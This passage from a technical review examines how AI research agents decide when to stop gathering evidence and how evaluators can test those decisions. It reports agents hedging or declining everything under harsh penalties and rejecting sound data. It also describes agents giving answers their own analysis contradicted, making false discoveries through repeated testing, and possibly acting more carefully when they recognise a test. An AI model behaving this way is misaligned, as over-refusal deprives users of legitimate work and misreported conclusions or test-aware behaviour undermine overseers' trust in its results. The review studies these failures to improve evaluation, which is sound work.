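A team can also leave the agent as it is and train a separate judge to decide when the evidence is sufficient. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called ProClaim that checks scientific claims, such as whether one protein activates another, against published papers. As ProClaim finds facts, it stores them outside the model's context. The judge reads this record and scores how sufficient it is from 0 to 1, and the agent stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four rounds.

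The trained judge is a tiny neural network that reads ten numbers summarising the record, including how relevant the papers are and whether they support or contradict the claim. The researchers trained it on an existing set of 279 claims and then tested it on claims from five expert databases in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics. They sampled 40 claims from each, and the published rates add up as follows:

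| How the agent decided to stop | Right verdicts, out of 200 | Average calls to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judge | 154 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 151 | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 145 | 2.3 |
| Random signal | 139 | 2.9 |
| Judge that always says "continue" | 137 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B as judge | 136 | 2.4 |
| Instruction to use all four rounds | 130 | 3.1 |

Ai and colleagues emphasise that the trained judge beat the fixed number of rounds, 77% to 65%, but a random signal also beat the fixed number, so it was a weak baseline. They also report that the trained judge significantly outperformed Haiku, but only on the three databases where the judge had scored highest of any method. Across all five databases, it led Haiku by 9 claims and Sonnet by 3.

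Still, a network this small judged whether the evidence was sufficient as well as a large language model did, using very little compute per decision. On one of the protein databases, the language-model judges were overconfident, while the small trained network was cautious. The scoring didn't reward that caution because it counted "uncertain" verdicts as failures, the same as wrong ones.

### How far the training carries over

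Several of these systems kept part of their advantage on new subjects. ProClaim's judge had not been trained on claims from the new databases, yet it got 29 of 40 astronomy claims right, more than the other methods. In nuclear physics it got 20 right, behind Haiku's 23. Liu and colleagues kept skin diseases out of CaRT's training, and CaRT still beat the simple rule on them, but by less than before. The untrained model and ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the rule on skin diseases. Mohamadi and colleagues found that the trade-off between mistakes and refusals also held on a medical benchmark their models had not trained on.

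These results all show transfer from one set of questions to another. None of the agents had to choose an experiment, spend resources on it and deal with noisy results, so the evidence that trained stopping would carry over to research is indirect. Even within question answering, the transfer from older to newer subjects was incomplete, and research on an open problem is probably further from the training data than skin diseases were from other diagnoses.

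### How the training goes wrong

An agent can learn to hedge everything if the penalty is too high. At a penalty of *L* = 20, the puzzle model in *Honesty over Accuracy* declined every puzzle. At *L* = 10, it temporarily declined 97% of the easy puzzles before that rate fell to about 10%. This resembles the early-stopping trap that Cheng and Huan found.

Hedging can even maximize the agent's expected reward. Suppose the agent loses 0.03 points for each pair of training runs. At *L* = 4, an agent that starts at 50% should keep running pairs until it is more than 90% sure of one answer. At *L* = 19, it should run none and report an inconclusive verdict, because it would lose more points becoming confident enough to answer than the answer could earn. A trainer who wants both caution and effort has to set the penalty and the deduction for experiments together.

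An agent may also learn to stop at a certain length. CaRT's medical pairs guard against this because both conversations in a pair have the same number of turns. But in its mathematics data, the examples of when to continue came from earlier points in the same solution, so they were always shorter than the examples of when to stop. A model trained on that data could learn part of the right behaviour from length alone.

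A reward for calibration can favor easy questions. The average reward of *p*² is 0.96 for a claim the agent is 98% sure of and 0.64 for one it is 80% sure of. This is harmless when somebody else sets the question, but an agent that can choose what to conclude would get a higher reward by answering a narrower question. Research agents already tend to do this without such a reward.

The hardest problem is that all these methods need to know the right answer during training, and in open research nobody has it. In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026), the training system tells an agent to stop after several searches in a row have added little. If the agent tries to stop while its searches are still useful, the system can tell it to continue for one more step. The main version decides this by checking how confident the agent is in the correct answer, though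 the paper also describes versions that don't use the answer.

Simulated laboratories such as Wellocate could supply it. A simulator with known starting odds and noise can also calculate the confidence the evidence justifies, so a trainer can reward the agent for matching that figure, whether or not its conclusion turns out to be right. A reward for right answers will often reinforce stopping too early. In the running example, an agent that announces success after one pair at 56% confidence will be right more than half the time.

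For open questions, the alternative is to reward an agent for conclusions that a reviewer finds convincing. With the automated reviewers described earlier, that would probably teach the agent to add caveats instead of running more experiments.

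## Checking whether an agent stops for the right reasons

Better training or a better harness may raise an agent's accuracy without improving its decisions about when to stop. Agents that stop for different reasons can be right equally often. Suppose three agents work through many copies of the running example, and half of the copies have a real effect. If the budget runs out before an agent is sure, it reports whichever answer is more likely.

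| When the agent stops | Right, budget of 16 pairs | Average pairs run | Right, budget of 32 pairs | Average pairs run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always after 16 pairs | 84% | 16 | 84% | 16 |
| When the budget runs out | 84% | 16 | 92% | 32 |
| When it is 95% sure of either answer | 84% | 14 | 92% | 20 |

With 16 pairs, accuracy doesn't distinguish the three agents. Doubling the budget makes the agent that stops by the clock distinguishable, but the other two still score the same and differ only in how many pairs they use.

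To find out what an agent responds to, an evaluator has to change something that should matter and see whether the agent's stopping point or conclusion changes. The comparison at matched steps in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* was one such test. Here are five others:

| What the evaluator changes | What the evaluator measures | What a good agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles the budget | Length and conclusion of each run | Spends the extra only on questions that are still open |
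| Removes or reverses the decisive evidence | Whether the agent stops, and what it concludes | Keeps going or reports an inconclusive verdict if the evidence is gone, and changes its conclusion if the evidence is reversed |
| Removes the effect (a null task) | Share of runs that announce a discovery | Reports no effect, and how large an effect it could have missed |
| Cuts the budget below what the question needs | Share of inconclusive verdicts | Leaves the question open and names the missing experiment |
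| Nothing, but collects many final claims | Stated confidence against the share that are right | Is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% |

### Doubling the budget

Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, asked agents clinical questions from recent systematic reviews, hid the reviews, and let the agents search the older literature for up to 40 messages. Gumus then gave three agents 80 messages on the 24 questions where any agent had reached the limit:

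| Agent | Questions answered, 40 messages | Questions answered, 80 messages | Average score, 40 messages | Average score, 80 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| muse-glimmer | 11 | 24 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| qwen3.8 | 15 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| ornith-1.5 | 4 | 17 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

Many of the low scores at 40 messages came from agents that were still searching when the limit cut them off. But chance also played a large part. Of the 42 runs that hit that limit, 15 finished within 40 messages when repeated with a larger budget. An evaluator should therefore run each question several times at both budgets before attributing a change to the budget.

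An agent that gives up equally often whether or not it can afford the next step is not responding to its budget. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) put a price on each tool and varied the budget so that an expensive research tool was first unaffordable and then affordable. GPT-5.4's use of that tool rose only from 0% to 3%.

Some evaluations hide this behaviour by restarting the agent. Kirgis and colleagues point to a leaderboard for AI post-training on which somebody prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early, so the score can't show when it would have stopped on its own. *RSIGym* (2026) suits this test better because it deducts each operation from the agent's budget, lets the agent check its balance, and allows the evaluator to vary the total budget while keeping the rest of the task fixed.

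### Withdrawing or reversing the evidence

One test gives the agent three logs of equal length. The first has 16 pairs that average 1.5 points, which makes the agent 98% sure that the change works. Subtracting 1 point from every pair lowers that probability to 50%, and subtracting 2 points instead lowers it to 2%. A good agent stops on the first log and concludes that the change works, runs more pairs on the second, and stops on the third and concludes that the change doesn't work. An agent that stops on all three is probably following the step count.

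Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, applied this idea to the conclusions agents draw from biological data. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about published studies of gene activity in individual cells, and made three edited versions of each dataset:

- **Intact evidence.** They shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed the samples, which should change nothing.
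- **Withdrawn evidence.** They removed what the answer depends on, for example by deleting the gene in question.
- **Reversed evidence.** They altered the data to support a different option, for example by swapping the values of two genes.

For each question, the researchers chose in advance a statistic that determines which option the data support, and recalculated it for every edited file. They then ran the same agents on every version. A correct answer counts as evidence-grounded if the agent also changes it or reports a problem when the evidence is removed, and follows the evidence when it is reversed.

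| Model | Right with the data | Right without any data | Credit kept after withdrawal | Followed reversed evidence | Right and evidence-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |

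Together, the three Claude models kept 77% of the benchmark's credit after the evidence was removed, and followed reversed evidence in only 61% of runs. Shuffling and renaming changed answers no more often than a simple rerun did, so the edits themselves did not confuse the agents.

The agents often noticed the problem and answered anyway. One question was which gene identifies a type of cell that lines blood vessels. When that gene was deleted from the dataset, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still chose PECAM1 as "the only option left". When evidence was withdrawn, the Claude models reported in 35% of runs that the data were not enough to answer the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer.

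This result was partly due to the format, which forced the agents to choose an option. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, the Claude models chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never with intact data. Their credit after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. Any test of stopping should allow an inconclusive verdict, so that evaluators don't mistake a forced guess for overconfidence.

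The agents may have been right to distrust the altered data, since one odd dataset shouldn't overturn decades of evidence that PECAM1 marks these cells. But a careful scientist would mention the conflict, and in most runs that kept the old answer, the agent did not. Prior knowledge seems to be a major cause of agents keeping the old answer. When Zhang and Li replaced gene names with meaningless codes on ten questions, the Claude models followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. An agent has less prior knowledge to rely on when a research question is new, so it may follow the evidence better, unless it treats its favourite hypothesis as established knowledge.

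Withdrawing the evidence also made the Claude models work longer, and the median run rose from 30 to 49 seconds. They mostly spent the extra time confirming that the data were missing, and then gave the same answer. An evaluator who measured only run length would have wrongly concluded that they respond well to missing evidence.

Zhang and Li also prove that no score based on a single run can detect the problem. Two agents can behave identically on the original data, and so receive the same score, but behave differently when the data changes. By default, AI judges that read the analysis usually scored a run that followed reversed evidence below one that ignored it, because they graded against the original answer. Telling them to reject answers that the agent's own analysis did not support mostly corrected this.

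With only eighteen questions, the 95% interval for how often Opus followed reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%. But a larger study, *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. It tested eight models on 203 life sciences tasks, many with planted flaws in the data or methods. The agent fully recognised the flaw in 425 evaluations, but in 126 of them its conclusions only partly reflected it.

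### Null tasks

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that a convincing result is weaker evidence the more often such results appear when there is nothing to find. Suppose an agent announces a discovery in 90% of tasks with a real effect and 5% of tasks without one. Its announcement multiplies the odds of a real effect by 18, which raises a probability of 50% to 95%. If it instead announces a discovery in 45% of tasks without an effect, the odds only double, and the probability rises to 67%. Evaluators can measure this false positive rate with null tasks, which have no effect to find. In the running example, they could give the agent a "change" that the training code ignores.

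Agents may need this test because they rarely expect a null result. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that AI models hypothesize no effect far less often than human researchers do.

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) made null tasks from 11 real datasets by shuffling each column separately, much as in the tests of POPPER. For each dataset, GPT-5.2-Codex answered a yes-or-no question on a scale from 0 to 100, in 100 runs on the real data and 100 on the shuffled data. The researchers trusted a "yes" only if the average answer on the real data was clearly above 50 and the two sets of answers barely overlapped.

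Only five of the 11 datasets passed, although a single run could produce a "yes" on any of them. On a question about student-to-teacher ratios, the agent's answers averaged 55.8, which leans towards "yes", but they overlapped too much with its answers on noise. When the agent found strong effects in shuffled data, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value.

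An agent that never finds anything would pass every null task, so evaluators also need matching tasks with something to find. Some models are already too cautious. In *DISCERN*, agents correctly accepted sound data in only 19 of 64 evaluations. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, did so in one of eight.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each task that an agent should carry out with a near-copy in which it should refuse or ask for clarification. The agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. An agent that acts at random with probability *q* passes a pair with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models passed 59.5% of pairs. The tasks were mostly office work such as bookings and file management, but the same scoring would suit pairs of experiments, one with a real effect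 and one without.

### How many null tasks are enough

If an agent makes false discoveries on 5% of null tasks (tasks with no real effect to find), the probability that it completes *n* independent null tasks without a false discovery is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so an evaluator needs about 60 null tasks with no false discoveries to say with 95% confidence that the agent's true rate is below 5%. After only ten such tasks, the rate could still be as high as 26% at the same confidence level.

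Such a strict test also fails many good agents. An evaluator who can afford more tasks can allow a mistake or two:

| False discoveries allowed | Null tasks needed | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

The evaluator has to choose the row in advance. Someone who plans 59 tasks, sees one false discovery and extends the test to 93 is peeking at the results, and an agent with a true false discovery rate of 5% would pass 7.5% of the time. To show that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs 299 tasks without a false discovery. Sixty reruns on one dataset don't count as 60 tasks, because an agent that handles that dataset well will probably do so every time.

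Showing that an agent is bad takes far fewer tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported false effects in 54% of the simulated employment trials described earlier. An agent with that rate would complete five null tasks without reporting a false effect only about 2% of the time.

### Questions the budget cannot settle

An evaluator can give an agent the same question with a budget of four pairs and with a budget of 100, and check that it reports an inconclusive verdict with four and an answer with 100. In the running example, an agent with four pairs could become 95% sure only if its results were extreme, which happens in about 1% of runs. With 100 pairs, at least 97% of runs would reach that certainty.

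In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) gave twelve models questions that no analysis could settle, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could make a forecast, search for more information or decline. They made a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54% when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators. In a related experiment, a panel of invented numbers had almost the same effect as a real one. A research agent with a folder full of plots may be under similar pressure to draw a conclusion.

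The models had some ability to tell the questions apart. They never declined any of the 864 matched questions that the panel could answer. When Aggarwal asked them to judge first whether a question was knowable, they called it unknowable 90% of the time and then made a forecast on only 0.4% of those. This step would be easy to add to a harness. Individual models varied widely around the average, with four never making a forecast on any panel and three making forecasts regardless of the panel.

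Aggarwal also calculated how well strategies that require no understanding would score. In some of the tests, every unanswerable question contained the word "will" and no answerable one did, so an agent that declined to answer whenever it saw that word would have scored perfectly. Evaluators of research agents should check for similar shortcuts. If every question that can't be settled comes with a budget of four pairs, an agent could pass by learning to recognize small budgets.

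### Calibration curves for final claims

To draw a calibration curve, an evaluator groups an agent's final claims by stated confidence and plots the share that are correct in each group. The evaluator should use claims made at the moment of stopping, because those are the ones a faulty stopping rule distorts. If the agent that counted every pair twice declared 50 successes at 94% confidence, the evaluator would expect 3 of them to be wrong but find about 10.

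*MagTrace* (2026) tested three versions of an agent that works out the magnetic order of materials from published papers. When the versions were at least 80% confident, their average confidence was 87% to 89%, but they were right 65%, 76% and 85% of the time. The last version looks close to calibrated, but the test covered only 18 materials, so the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 70% to 98%, even though the agent worked on each material six times.

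*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can be perfectly calibrated just by always stating its average success rate, so the evaluator should report discrimination alongside the calibration curve.

### Stopping the evaluation itself

All these tests require many runs, so evaluators must also decide when to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a software library from the UK AI Security Institute that determines when an evaluation has collected enough data. It repeatedly estimates a model's score with a Bayesian method and stops when the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width. According to the method, this interval has a 97% probability of containing the true score. Optstop can stop repeating one question while it continues with others, and it can also end the test if the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

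Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, most with 200 questions asked ten times each. He ran every trial and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have cut the number of trials by 57% to 97%, or 81% on average, and changed the score by an average of only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reduction was largest for scores on a continuous scale, because each one carries more information than a pass or fail.

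The savings would be smaller in a test with fewer repeats. In the setting that saved 97%, optstop would have stopped after 54 trials, before the model had attempted most of the 200 questions. That is fine for an average score but could miss a rare, serious failure. When a measured success rate falls below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval around that rate as five times wider, so that it runs more trials. An evaluator counting false discoveries on null tasks would want this safeguard, since a good agent's rate should be close to zero. None of the nine settings had a rate low enough to trigger it, though Pilditch tested it separately.

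The interval can also be too narrow. In simulations of pass-or-fail scores, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. The fixed count of null tasks is safer for supporting a claim that an agent's false discovery rate is below 5%.

### What the tests can miss

Like the training methods, most of these tests need a known right answer. A simulated laboratory provides one, but it also limits what can go wrong, because its designers have already decided which hypotheses are possible and how noisy the results are. Good behaviour in one field also may not carry over to another. In *DISCERN*, models ranked in nearly the same order for computation used across eight areas of life science, but their rankings for how well they judged evidence varied much more. GPT-6 Astra declined to propose a hypothesis in every eligible life-science case where the evidence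 contradicted its expectations, but followed such evidence in a small set of physics tasks.

An agent may also recognise a test and behave more carefully than it would in real work. Traces left by editing the data can reveal the test. While Zhang and Li were developing theirs, one agent discovered a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file. Zhang and Li then rewrote every file, including the originals, in the same way. Shuffled columns are a more obvious sign of a test, because real data almost always contain some relationships.

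Asking the agent why it stopped does not solve these problems. Zhang and Li cite earlier work showing that a model's written reasoning need not reflect what produced its answer. An evaluator can instead change the evidence and watch what the agent does, but the result describes only the agent's behaviour under the changes tried. Checking claims against execution records can catch an invented result, and grading by a paper's original authors can assess questions that no simulator covers, but neither shows what the agent would have done with different evidence.

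A team can run one of these tests during real research by giving the agent a list of ideas that includes a change that does nothing, under a name as plausible as the others. The team then knows the right answer for that idea, and the agent has little to distinguish the test from its ordinary work. With one such change per project, though, the team would need 59 projects without a false discovery to show that the rate of false discoveries is below 5%.
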